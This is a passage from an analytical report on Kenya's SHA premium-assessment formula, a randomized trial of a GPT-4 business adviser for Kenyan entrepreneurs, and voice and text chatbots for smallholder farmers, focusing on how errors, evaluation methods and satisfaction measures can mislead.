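A similar problem affects a figure from Embakasi, on the eastern edge of Nairobi. A volunteer health worker there, whom The Elephant calls Grace, says most of the people she registers get a premium of 650 shillings a month. The article puts this at 10 per cent or more of income for those below the poverty line. The calculation seems to divide a whole household's premium by the poverty line for one adult, 7,193 shillings a month in towns. For a family that counts as three adults and lives exactly on the line, 650 shillings is 3 per cent of its monthly income of 21,579. Its correct premium would be 593 shillings.

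Many of Grace's clients are probably much poorer than this, and for them 650 shillings is a serious overcharge. But the example also shows that even with a perfect formula, families below the poverty line would still receive bills unless the government paid their premiums. Kenya's *Social Health Insurance Act* (2023) provides such subsidies for "indigent" people, whom it defines as those who cannot meet the basic necessities of life. SHA uses the means test to identify them, so an overestimate can deprive a household of its subsidy as well as raise its bill.

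SHA's charges are even harder to pay when a full year is due at once. From about June 2025, hospitals told patients to pay for a full year before treatment, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Kenyans Frustrated as SHA Scraps Monthly Payments, Demands Full Year Upfront*. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes near Nairobi's Dandora dump and has four children, registered at a public hospital after she broke her leg. SHA assessed her at 650 shillings a month and asked for 7,800. Her friends raised less than half of that, and the hospital sent her home for a week before operating. At the minimum rate, a year would have cost 3,600 shillings, which her friends might have nearly covered.

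Hers is only one case, and The Elephant doesn't report her income, so the exact overcharge is unknown. Grace says people are dying at home because they can't pay. Nobody has measured how many Kenyans went without treatment because of an overestimate rather than the minimum charge, the annual payment or having no money.

### The consultants' warning

SHA hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the formula before the launch. In a report obtained by the reporters, IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It found that the survey over-represented middle-income households, had very few data points from the poorest areas, and was out of date after several economic shocks. IDinsight considered the formula highly likely to miscalculate what people should pay unless it was retrained on new data.

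The first fault adds to the problem in the derivation, because a formula fitted to few very poor households has to extrapolate to estimate their incomes. The second is distribution shift. A family that bought a phone and a radio before the shocks still owns them after its earnings fall, so the same answers now correspond to a lower income. Inflation has the opposite effect, because it raises incomes in shillings even when people can buy no more with them. The age of the survey alone therefore doesn't show that SHA overestimates incomes in general, though families whose earnings collapsed would certainly fare badly.

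No newer national survey was available, so IDinsight proposed adjustments. A first model would sort households into low, middle and high income, and a second would place each one in a narrower band. Fixed rules would then override some results, for instance by putting any household whose head was retired, a housewife or out of work in the band for 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. IDinsight also wanted to drop some questions about assets and family members from the first step.

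They delivered the code at the end of September 2024, days before the launch, and reported "a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households". They would not guarantee an overall improvement and said they could not give accuracy figures without current national data.

The reporters also rebuilt the adjusted version, which put 47 per cent of households in the correct band, compared with 54 per cent for the simple regression. Their account doesn't make clear whether these shares cover all households or only poor ones. The adjusted version also overcharged more low-income households. Some that should have paid 300 shillings got bills of 800 or more.

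These findings conflict less than they seem to, because IDinsight collected new data while the reporters tested both versions on the 2021 survey. An adjustment that suits the 2024 economy could easily be less accurate on 2021 data. IDinsight's 7 per cent may also be a relative gain, which would raise a 54 per cent success rate only to about 58 per cent. Either way, the adjustment at best slightly improved a formula that made large errors, and sorting households into bands adds no information about them.

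It is also unclear which version of the formula SHA uses. In November 2025 it told the reporters that it used the simple regression. But that formula should give almost every household a different amount, and the same amounts recur. Grace's clients and Peris Nduta were all assigned 650 shillings, and two people whose online complaints appeared in separate news reports were both assigned 1,030. That suggests SHA sorts households into bands, perhaps like those IDinsight proposed.

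### Relying on the poor to appeal

Khaoya worked on the early design in 2023 as a health economist at Palladium, a consultancy that the US aid agency funded to advise the health ministry. He told the reporters that the designers knew the formula would make mistakes. They could try to classify poor households correctly and undercharge some rich ones, or classify rich households correctly and overcharge more poor ones. He said the government chose the second option.

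His reason was that a rich household that gets a low bill "will never own up", so SHA would never find that mistake, while a poor household with a high bill has every incentive to object. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report the same argument in their shorter account of the investigation. IDinsight also relied on appeals and recommended a way for people to contest unfair predictions.

The argument is reasonable as far as it goes. If only one kind of error will ever be reported, there is something to be said for making that kind and then fixing it. But it works only if poor people know they can appeal, can afford to, and win when they are right. If a is the share of overcharged households that know about appeals, f the share of those that file one and s the share of appeals that succeed, the share of mistakes corrected is

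a × f × s

With each at 50 per cent, SHA would correct one mistake in eight.

Experience with the old fund, the NHIF, suggests that the share of overcharged households that appeal (a) could be very low. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Improving citizen engagement in health insurance* summarizes research on rural households, which found that 93 per cent of people didn't know of any way to complain to the NHIF. Those who did know mostly went to a branch office, which was expensive for poor families. If awareness of SHA's appeals were equally low, at least 93 of every 100 overcharged households would keep overpaying even if SHA granted every appeal.

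Appealing has become easier since then. SHA says it has built appeals into the means-testing system, and K24 Digital's *How to appeal SHA contributions using your phone* describes a process that needs no visit to an office. Under *The Social Health Insurance (Tribunal Procedure) Rules* (2024), a member can also take a decision to a tribunal within 30 days. That is a short time for someone who registers while healthy and first tries to use the insurance months later.

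A more serious obstacle was that SHA typically did not consider appeals against bills below 1,000 shillings, as Muchangi (2025) reported in January 2025 in *Jua Kali Kenyans paying Sh600 to SHA*. (*Jua kali*, Swahili for "hot sun", is the Kenyan name for informal work.) The average bill at the time was about 600 shillings. By SHA's own later figures, 92 per cent of informal households have premiums of 850 shillings or less, so if the practice continued, these households could not get a correction. They would include nearly all the poor families whose appeals were supposed to justify the design. For example, a family wrongly charged 650 shillings instead of 300 would be too poor to pay the bill but unable to appeal it.

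There seems to be no public count of how many people have appealed or how many have succeeded. The only outcome on record is that of Florence Atieno, from the poor Nairobi neighbourhood of Huruma, who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant. She tried the automated appeal line, which turned her down without giving a reason.

One engineer who worked on the model said that when the first revenue projections came in, the government asked whether the formula could have "a higher yield so that people contribute more". It isn't known whether anyone changed the formula in response. But an insurer that needs money has little incentive to look for overcharges, and SHA both sends the bills and handles the first appeal.

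### SHA's reply

SHA answered the investigation on 6 May 2026. Its strongest argument was that the old NHIF system took a larger share of income from poorer people. Someone earning 10,000 shillings a month informally paid 500, or 5 per cent, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17 per cent. A flat 2.75 per cent is clearly fairer, provided the income is right. A household correctly assessed at 10,000 shillings now owes 300, which is 200 less than before. If SHA overestimates that household's income by more than 82 per cent, the premium exceeds 500 shillings and the household pays more than it did under the NHIF.

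SHA also published the distribution of assessments, which Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reports:

| Monthly premium (shillings) | Share of informal households | Income this implies (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% | up to about 18,200 |
| 501–850 | 47% | about 18,200 to 30,900 |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% | about 36,400 to 127,200 |
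| Above 3,500 | 0.4% | above 127,300 |

SHA takes this as evidence that it protects low-income households. The figures do show that very high bills are rare, despite stories on social media of unemployed people charged 3,500 shillings. Still, 54.5 per cent of households have premiums above the old fee of 500. The figures don't show whether the right households are in the low bands, because a formula that pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle would also put 92 per cent of households in a narrow range. To find out, SHA would have to compare assessments with measured incomes for a sample of members.

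In the fullest account of the reply, published by Nairobi Leo, SHA says it groups households with similar incomes and charges everyone in a group that group's lowest rate, using a "lower bound estimate" to allow for errors. If so, the reporters' reconstruction overstates the real charges, because it leaves out this step.

How much the adjustment helps depends on its size, which SHA hasn't published. Cutting every rural estimate by 28 per cent would remove the average overestimate for households one standard deviation below the mean, but those two standard deviations below would still face an overestimate of 38 per cent. Rich households, whom the formula already undercharges, would get the same 28 per cent cut.

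SHA also said that some of the questions the documentary mocked were for future modelling and don't affect current premiums (People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026)). It promised clearer decisions, faster reviews and corrections where it finds genuine errors.

### Promised reviews and court rulings

Deputy President Kithure Kindiki had made a similar promise in February 2025, when he said the government would adjust the tool so that motorcycle-taxi riders "will not be asked to pay what they cannot afford" (Kenyans.co.ke, *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry*, 2025). Nine months later, SHA described the formula to the reporters as a simple regression on the 2021 survey, which suggests little had changed.

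The courts have criticized the scheme twice without stopping it. In July 2024 the High Court struck down parts of the law because the public had too little say in it. An appeal court suspended that ruling, which let the scheme launch in October. allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026) reports that the president's office ran the reform itself and cut parliamentary scrutiny from 14 days to three. This fits one insider's statement to the reporters that the means test was "bulldozed through" against resistance in the health ministry.

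In March 2026 the High Court declared the launch unconstitutional because the necessary systems were not yet in place. Justice Bahati Mwamuye left the scheme running, since more than 18.7 million people had already enrolled and closing it could have done more harm. *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules* (Gitonga, 2026) reports that the judge gave the government 90 days to file a plan with fair and effective means testing for informal workers, followed by quarterly progress reports for a year. The deadline passed in mid-June. It is unclear whether the government filed the plan, and SHA was still using the means test in late November.

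### Who pays, and what could replace the formula

President Ruto told Parliament in November 2026 that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered with SHA. Far fewer were paying at the end of March, when SHA had only 4.78 million active contributors among its 12.6 million informal and 4.2 million salaried principal members. If all the salaried members were active, only about 0.6 million informal members, or 5 per cent, were paying. If a quarter of the salaried members had lapsed, the share of informal members paying would still be only about 13 per cent. Kahenda's *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums* reports that the number of payers had risen only to about 5 million by the time registrations reached 32.2 million.

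Beatrice Kairu, a health policy expert quoted in The Standard's *Health reforms*, blames the algorithm's mistakes for this and proposes simpler rates based on income. The mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because under the NHIF, which charged a flat fee and used no algorithm, 80 per cent of the members who were supposed to pay 500 shillings a month missed at least some months. Simpler rates would be easier to understand and contest, but SHA would still have to find out people's incomes or trust what they declared.

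In 2020/21, Kenya's NHIF also ran a subsidy programme in which health volunteers and village elders in many counties drew up lists of poor households. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?* found that local politicians influenced the choices, the lists left out some eligible families, and many of those chosen never learned that they were insured. Of the 882,291 households enrolled, only 48 per cent completed biometric registration.

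KEMRI-Wellcome recommends a standard electronic means test with checks by the community. *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem*, a 2026 article on the same programme, also urges community validation and reports that stakeholders worried about exclusion and manipulation under SHA's test. A neighbour can tell SHA that a family's harvest failed, which no question about roofs or radios would reveal. SHA would need to guard against favouritism, but it would learn of some mistakes before families had to choose between the premium and food.

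## A GPT-4 business adviser for small firms in Kenya

Shopkeepers can ignore a chatbot's advice, unlike the premium that SHA charges families. A randomized trial in Kenya in 2023 shows that this freedom may protect some owners much better than others from bad suggestions.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 640 business owners across Kenya, recruited through Facebook advertisements. They ran food stalls, poultry farms, internet cafés and similar businesses, and most made monthly profits of 2,650 to 55,000 shillings. The typical owner was 26, had been in business for a year and held a college degree, so the results may not apply to older or less educated traders.

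A random half of the owners, 322 people, got free use of an assistant on WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI had released that March. Its instructions were to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs and avoid costly or high-tech ideas. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and owners could reply with a number to hear more about that suggestion. During development, the team asked Kenyan entrepreneurs whether the replies were clear, relevant and practical. This was a sensible check, but it gave only indirect evidence of whether the advice makes money. The researchers also warned users that the assistant could be wrong and that they should think carefully about which advice to follow.

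As a placebo, the other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that people rarely read such material, and only one participant mentioned a guide when describing changes to their business. Because both groups had received some help, they had a similar reason to tell the researchers that business was going well.

The owners answered three surveys before the launch and four over roughly two months after it, and 622 of them completed all seven. Each survey asked for sales and profits over the past 7 days and the past 30 days, with zero for a business that had closed. The researchers put the four answers on a common scale

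z = (owner's figure − control group's average) / control group's standard deviation

and combined them into one index, after capping the most extreme 1 per cent of values. These are the owners' own reports, and many small traders keep poor records, which is a good reason to ask four times.

### Opposite effects behind a small average

The researchers had planned to compare owners who were below the median on this index before the trial with those above it. They found:

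| Owners | Effect of access (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Weak at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.007 |
| Strong at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gap between strong and weak | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.013 |

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, in the version that *Management Science* accepted, reports that the assistant made weak firms perform nearly 10 per cent worse and may have improved strong firms' performance by over 15 per cent.

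The percentage for weak firms may be too low. According to the published appendix by Otis and colleagues, one standard deviation of monthly profit in the control group was about 27,900 shillings, so a fall of 0.09 is about 2,500 shillings. That is 10 per cent of the average control firm's profit of 25,700, but weak firms presumably earned less than the average. For a firm earning 15,000 shillings, it would be 17 per cent. (This assumes that the effect on the index applies equally to monthly profit.)

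The overall effect is close to zero because it averages a negative effect in one half of the firms (−0.09) and a positive effect in the other (0.19), which gives 0.05. Suppose two stalls each make a profit of 10,000 shillings a month and two shops each make 30,000. If an assistant lowers each stall's profit by 1,000 shillings and raises each shop's by 1,000, the average effect is zero, even though each stall has lost a tenth of its profit.

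Average profit in shillings can rise even when half the owners earn less. If the stalls' profits fall by 10 per cent and the shops' profits rise by 15 per cent, total profit rises from 80,000 to 87,000 shillings, or almost 9 per cent. But the stall owners are worse off, and they are the poorer half, whom a charity or ministry would most want to help.

### How far to trust the split

Researchers can split a sample in many ways and report whichever split gives a result. If they test three independent splits and there are no real differences, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent. Otis and colleagues registered three splits in August 2023, before the follow-up surveys, by earlier performance, gender and use of ChatGPT. Only performance made a detectable difference. Correcting for the three tests raises its p-value from 0.01 to 0.03,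 which is still fairly convincing.

The gap is not just weak firms recovering and strong firms slipping back, since that would happen in the control group too. It is also unexpected given earlier studies, in which AI help with writing and customer support mostly benefited weaker workers.

The gain for strong firms is less certain because its confidence interval includes zero. The results also depend on which version of the index is used. The team had registered four, and the two that used a transformation similar to a logarithm gave the weakest results. According to the appendix, this transformation puts a firm that reports zero more than five standard deviations below the mean. That is a sound reason to prefer the index without the transformation, though it is less suited to measuring proportional changes.

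Maia (2023), a project that builds a rival AI mentor, suggested that the loss might be a temporary dip, since turning round a struggling business takes longer than improving a healthy one. The two-month trial was too short to rule this out. It is good evidence that the adviser harmed weak firms over that period, but nobody has yet repeated it.

### From harder questions to different choices

The explanation for the gap changed between versions of the paper. In the first abstract, from December 2023, Otis and colleagues said that strong firms gained over 20 per cent and that weak firms did worse because they asked for help with harder problems.

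In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured whether it was closer to a description of a business in desperate trouble or of one with few problems. One owner whose question scored as very hard faced bankruptcy because of low demand, while another whose question scored as easy had 20,000 shillings to spend on a second location. Weak owners' questions were 0.22 standard deviations harder on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

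Hard problems are a good reason for advice not to help, but they don't explain why weak owners who received it did worse than weak owners in the control group, who had the same kinds of problems. Advice can cause a loss only if the owner acts on it in a way that costs money.

By mid-2024 the researchers had dropped this explanation. Weak owners sent a median of 9 messages and strong owners 8.5, on similar topics. A model trained to tell weak owners from strong ones by their questions was right 49 per cent of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 52 per cent of the time. The model did no better with the assistant's replies.

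Weak and strong owners made different changes to their businesses after getting the assistant. When surveys asked about recent changes, 41 per cent of weak owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Among strong owners, it lowered the share by about 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Strong owners with the assistant used about 20 per cent more rare words, such as "detergent" and "rabbit", than strong owners without it, which suggests that they made changes specific to their own trade.

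The later explanation is better because it accounts for harm, but it also has gaps. Failing to find a difference in the questions doesn't prove there was none, especially when an earlier measure of the same messages had suggested one. Both explanations also came after the researchers had seen the results.

The change in owners' behaviour also seems too small to explain the loss. If the assistant led only 12 more owners in every hundred to discount or advertise, and this caused the whole 10 per cent average loss, those 12 would have lost an average of over 80 per cent of their business. Owners may have left discounts out of their survey answers, or those who already gave discounts may have made them deeper. Otherwise, something else must have contributed to the loss.

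It is also unclear how much of this was poor judgement. An owner can cut prices without capital, but needs money to stock a new product. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether better guidance could improve weak owners' choices or whether the cause is a deeper difference in skills. The remedy depends on the answer, because a warning about discounts would help an owner who misjudges them but not one who can't afford anything else.

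### What owners did with the advice

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review article for managers, gives examples from the strong group. An internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories. A car-wash owner brought in a detergent that customers wanted and sold cold sodas to people waiting. Another owner found a different source of power for blackouts.

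The weak owners' changes were more generic. One reported discounting some products and painting the shop as advertising. Another offered discounts on purchases above 1,000 shillings and posted products online. Any of these might work for some shops, but discounts are expensive for a business with thin margins. Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 shillings, sells it for 100 and sells 100 of them a week. If it cuts the price by 10 per cent and sells 105, its weekly sales fall from 10,000 to 9,450 shillings and its profit from 2,000 to 1,050. It would have to sell 200 a week to earn the same profit as before.

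Two full conversations in the appendix show the difference. A milk seller from the weak group had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The assistant suggested bulk discounts, loyalty points and small gifts such as tea leaves, all of which would have further reduced the seller's margin. The seller later tried other dairy products, which customers didn't like. When the seller reported that yoghurt had failed, the assistant's first new suggestion was to make cheese.

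An owner in the strong group, who ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, argued with the assistant. The owner pointed out that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that passengers passing through were a poor guide to what regular customers wanted. The owner tried a special meal before deciding whether to change the whole menu. The appendix doesn't give either owner's profits, so the conversations show two ways of using the tool but not which one was profitable.

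They do reveal a fault in the assistant. Its instructions were to learn about the business first and then make suggestions, but in both conversations the first reply was a list of five ideas and no questions. It therefore left most of the work of fitting the advice to the business to the owner. (Health workers in Kano, Nigeria, the subject of a later section, also have to choose among AI suggestions.)

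### What usage and satisfaction figures would have missed

About 85 per cent of owners with access used the assistant, sending 4,810 messages in total. Heavy use was not a sign of benefit, since weak owners sent slightly more messages on average than strong ones, 19 against 16. A company running the assistant without a control group would probably have been pleased with this level of use.

Owners' ratings of their business advice also would not have revealed that the weak owners were losing money. The surveys asked owners how good, relevant and easy to get their advice from all sources had been. After correcting for multiple tests, the researchers found that access to the assistant made no detectable difference to these ratings. They also found no consistent pattern when they looked at weak and strong owners separately.

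Willingness to pay is also weak evidence that advice helps a business. Mehmood (2024) tested business training by text message in Kenya and found that owners engaged little with it and that it had no effect in the longer run. They were still willing to pay a small amount for it, which suggests that they valued access.

Even their own accounts could have misled owners about the assistant's effect. The average monthly profit of owners with the assistant rose by 37 per cent, from about 19,000 shillings before the launch to 26,000 after it. In the control group it rose by 28 per cent, from 20,100 to 25,700, so most of the growth would have happened anyway. A weak owner whose profit rose by 15 per cent might have credited the assistant with the gain, unaware that profit would have risen by more without it.

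The assistant also had no way to improve from users' feedback, so it learned nothing when the milk seller told it that the yoghurt had failed. Researchers could read the messages later, and such logs help show what people want. GiveDirectly (2026), in *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, used them to study a chatbot that the charity had offered to 832 recipients of cash grants in Rwanda. But these logs rarely include what users earned afterwards.

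### Later trials

GPT-4 is an old model by now, and a newer one might give better advice or ask better questions first. Whether the Kenyan pattern would hold with such a model is still unknown. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 could answer this, but their public registrations describe plans rather than results:

- In Uganda, Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered a year-long trial that measures entrepreneurs' sales and profits. It was due to end in mid-November 2026.
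- In Chile, Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, planned to test a short online course that teaches owners to use generative AI for tasks such as marketing and record-keeping, with an end date of October 2026.
- In Pakistan, J-PAL's *AI Saathi* describes a pilot with 200 women who borrow from a microfinance lender, in four groups of 50. Some will get business advice from the assistant, some emotional support, some both and some neither.

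The Pakistani pilot is probably too small to detect a loss like the one in Kenya. Splitting each group into weak and strong halves would leave about 25 women in each half, compared with about 160 people in the Kenyan trial. If the data were otherwise similar, the margin of error would be about two and a half times as wide, and an effect of −0.09 would have a confidence interval from roughly −0.24 to +0.06.

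*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports results from a randomized study of students. The 36 who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6 per cent on their business plans, compared with 60.5 per cent for the 16 who did not (p = 0.047). This is encouraging for teaching, but the students weren't running firms in the study, and a well-written plan is only a proxy for a profitable business.

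Other teams have changed the design of the adviser. In Kenya, the charity Educate! is developing an AI coach that asks young owners to log their sales and expenses every day. It calculates their profit, points out missing costs and can pass harder problems to human advisers. This seems a promising remedy, since an assistant with data on a shop's profit margin can calculate whether a discount would eliminate it.

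Klinger (2026), in *Impact Numbers*, reports a survey of coffee farmers in Colombia who used Maia's coach on WhatsApp. Two months after they started, the share keeping financial records had risen from 56 to 78 per cent. The survey had no randomized control group, and the published changes are in farmers' practices rather than their profits.

David Holtz, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told Columbia Business School that some evidence suggests human coaches can help owners make better use of AI advice, but he named no study. He thinks the assistant is "just a few tweaks away" from helping the overwhelming majority of people. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, mentions forthcoming work by Nicholas Otis in which a differently designed mentor gave quite different results with similar owners. Holtz and Klinger could both be right, but neither gives figures to check.

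A trial in Tanzania may be the most informative of the new ones, because it tests an AI assistant with and without training. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* describes four groups: one got lessons by phone, one got a voice assistant that answers questions in Kiswahili, one got both and one got neither. The intervention ended in July 2026. If the results show that weak owners lost money with the assistant alone but not with both, that would be good evidence that they lacked business knowledge rather than capital.

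## Chatbots that advise smallholder farmers

Farmers usually wait much longer than shopkeepers to find out whether advice was good. Many also ask for it aloud, in a language that the software handles less well than English. Several organizations have built chatbots for them anyway, largely because human advisers are scarce. Kenya has about one trained farming adviser, or extension worker, for every 1,000 farmers.

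One of the best-documented projects is the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) Initiative, which worked in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-year, $4 million grant from the Gates Foundation, meant to reach farmers with little schooling or digital experience, particularly women. GIZ, Germany's development agency, ran the project, and five teams each built a prototype. Some prototypes work through WhatsApp or an app, while others answer ordinary phone calls and don't require a smartphone.

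### One question about beans

In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) use the example of a farmer in Embu County, Kenya, to show how these systems work. The rains are late, so she phones the service and asks in Swahili when to plant her beans.

1. A speech-recognition model turns the recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model turns the text into English.
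3. The software works out that the question is about beans and needs a weather forecast, which it requests from an outside provider. It then searches a library of farming manuals for advice on planting beans in Kenya.
4. An LLM writes an answer in English from the forecast and the passages it was given.
5. A translation model turns the answer into Swahili.
6. A speech model reads it aloud.

The farmer hears the answer five to eight seconds after asking. One team's slower prototype took just under ten seconds on average, after the team had cut the delay by a factor of 25, so its early callers must have waited about four minutes on average.

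In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot searches a library of documents and its LLM answers from the results. Developers can choose the documents behind the advice and trace a bad answer to its source. But the search can return the wrong passage, and the LLM can add claims that aren't in any of the documents.

### How errors accumulate

If three steps each handle 90 per cent of questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the share that comes through intact is

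0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73 per cent. The bean question goes through six steps:

| Each step is right | Intact after three steps | Intact after six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 98% | 94% | 89% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% |

For 90 per cent of questions to survive all six steps, each step has to be right 98.3 per cent of the time.

Errors at different steps are probably not independent, because a strong accent or a noisy line makes several steps harder at once. If three steps are each right 90 per cent of the time, all three are right on 90 per cent of questions when they always fail on the same ones, but on only 70 per cent when they never do. Clustered errors are therefore likely to raise the overall success rate but concentrate the failures on certain people. For example, suppose each step is right 98 per cent of the time for 80 farmers who speak standard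 Swahili and 58 per cent of the time for 20 who speak a dialect. Each step is still right 90 per cent of the time overall, and all three are right on 79 per cent of questions, but that share is 94 per cent for the first group and 20 per cent for the second.

Good components can also work badly together. The general formula for three steps A, B and C is

P(all right) = P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B)

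and a translation model may do worse on a machine's transcript than on the text its developers tested it with. This seems to have happened with Gikuyu, a major Kenyan language. Three organizations in the project collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and trained the best Gikuyu speech-recognition model then available. When they added translation, the results were much poorer. Collis and colleagues suspect the marks that Gikuyu writers put over some vowels. Speech models transcribe these marks inconsistently, and translation models give quite different translations depending on which marks are there. Gikuyu also has no standard spelling to settle the matter. This is distribution shift inside the software, since one model's output doesn't look like the next model's training data.

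Language software generally handles Hindi well, but it still has trouble with farming words. One system transcribed "mushroom" as a similar-sounding Hindi word, translated that as "mosquitoes" and searched for that instead. Translation models also sometimes translated the Hindi word for paddy rice as "money". *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) lists accurate speech recognition and local terms among the keys to building a voice service in India.

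These mistakes are probably less dangerous than ones that are harder to notice. A farmer who asks about mushrooms and gets an answer about mosquitoes knows that something went wrong and can ask again. She is much less likely to notice a problem when the answer is about the right crop but gives the wrong fertilizer dose.

Newer LLMs can translate and answer in one step for Swahili and Hindi, which reduces the chances for error. The improvement is smaller for languages with the least training data, whose speakers are often the people the project most wanted to reach.

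### High satisfaction among 800 farmers

In early 2025, a survey company interviewed 800 farmers and 20 extension workers who had used the prototypes, according to BMZ Digital's *From waiting weeks to instant answers*. The main result was a net promoter score, which comes from asking people how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend something:

score = percentage who answer 9 or 10 − percentage who answer 0 to 6

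The prototypes' scores averaged about 60, compared with benchmarks of 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar for digital farm services. Women gave higher scores than men.

In the same survey, 33 per cent of farmers did not find the information easy to understand, and this was more common among the less educated. The sample was unusually well educated, with 30 per cent reporting a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification. The share among ordinary smallholders is therefore probably above a third, though perhaps not by much. If, for example, 20 per cent of farmers with higher education had trouble, about 39 per cent of the others must have. In a population where only 5 per cent had higher education, the overall share would then be about 38 per cent.

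Understanding the advice was often not enough for farmers to apply it. Half of those who had not applied it said they couldn't get or afford inputs such as seed or fertilizer. Even agronomically correct advice can be useless in these cases. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports the same problem from later user tests in Kenya and India, where farmers sometimes lacked the exact product the chatbot recommended. Collis and colleagues conclude that chatbots need to be combined with services that ease such constraints. A chatbot could also ask what the farmer has and can afford before recommending anything.

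### What Farmer.Chat's users did with the advice

Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, is the most widely studied of the prototypes. It launched in Kenya in October 2023 on the messaging service Telegram and later moved to its own app. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) reported more than 15,000 users and 300,000 questions across four countries in their paper *Farmer.Chat*. According to Rural 21, Digital Green now counts over a million users.

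It is hard to tell from the early usage figures how useful the chatbot was. In Kenya, 8,805 users, including extension workers and farmers who advise their neighbours, had sent about 225,500 questions. But 35 per cent of users sent nearly 80 per cent of the questions, or about 59 each, compared with about eight each for everyone else. In February 2024 the team added follow-up questions that users could send with one tap, and at peak times these made up over 45 per cent of interactions. This may have helped people who struggled to phrase a question, but it also means that the number of questions can rise without any change in how much farmers need or use the advice.

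60 Decibels, which also ran the AIEP survey, looked more closely at behaviour in its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). It interviewed 450 Kenyan users by phone in July and August 2025. They gave Farmer.Chat a net promoter score of 63, and 78 per cent said their farming season had been "much better" because of the advice.

The study then did something more useful. Digital Green supplied each user's last three questions and the chatbot's replies. Interviewers saw only the questions, so they couldn't prompt anyone with the right answer. They asked what the farmer had done, and analysts later compared this with the reply:

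| Share of all 450 users | |
|---|---|
| Remembered at least one of the questions | 96% |
| Took some action or decision because of the reply | 66% |
| Did something that matched the reply at least partly | 49% |
| Did something that matched it completely | about 24% |

(The last figure follows from 39 per cent of the 282 actions that the analysts compared.)

At least 29 in every 100 users therefore credited Farmer.Chat with a much better season without having followed its recent advice even in part. Some may have followed earlier advice, since the comparison covered only three questions. But one of the study's examples suggests that users may also credit the chatbot for changes it didn't recommend. A farmer asked how many meals a day a dairy cow should have, and the reply recommended two or three balanced meals. The farmer increased the cow's feed from 50 to 70 kilograms a day, added young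 maize plants, and reported that milk production rose from 18 to 22 litres. The extra feed may well have caused the increase, but the printed reply didn't recommend it.

Farmers' confidence was also only loosely related to whether they had applied the advice. Among those who had applied none of it, 79 per cent said they were much more confident in their farming decisions, compared with 85 per cent of those who had applied it.

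60 Decibels also classed 61 per cent of the users as "meaningful users", against a Kenyan benchmark of 27 per cent. To qualify, a farmer has to give a score of 9 or 10, say that the service met all or most of their needs, and report a much better season because of it. All three criteria are opinions, so the measure is a stricter satisfaction score. It does not include how often farmers used the service or what they did with the answers.

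The choice of respondents may also have skewed the results. Only 19 per cent of the people approached completed an interview, and 51 per cent of those who did had a university or polytechnic education. If 30 per cent of the people who didn't respond had a much better season thanks to the chatbot, the share among everyone approached would be 39 per cent instead of 78.

Measuring satisfaction is still useful to developers, because unhappy users asked for more detailed and more local advice. But farmers can judge whether an answer is quick and clear long before they can tell whether it was right. In the Kenyan business trial, too, owners' ratings of the advice did not show that the weaker firms were losing money.

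*Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian chatbot whose drafts an extension officer checks before farmers see them. Most of the 36 farmers surveyed estimated that the tool had saved most of their crop, and the paper concludes that it has a "direct positive impact on farmers' livelihoods". The farmers' estimates can't support that conclusion because there was no comparison group. The officer's check is still a sensible safeguard, because an officer may catch a wrong dose that a farmer would miss.

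### Comparing answers with experts' facts

In 2024, Digital Green's main test of accuracy was "faithfulness", which an LLM scored by comparing each answer with the documents the system had retrieved. Nearly 80 per cent of answers scored high. But an answer can score high even if the document it draws on is out of date or about the wrong region.

Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, used a stricter test. Agronomists corrected the answers to nearly 12,000 questions, and the team broke these answers into single facts, such as the size and date of the first dose of urea for rice. It then scored models on two measures:

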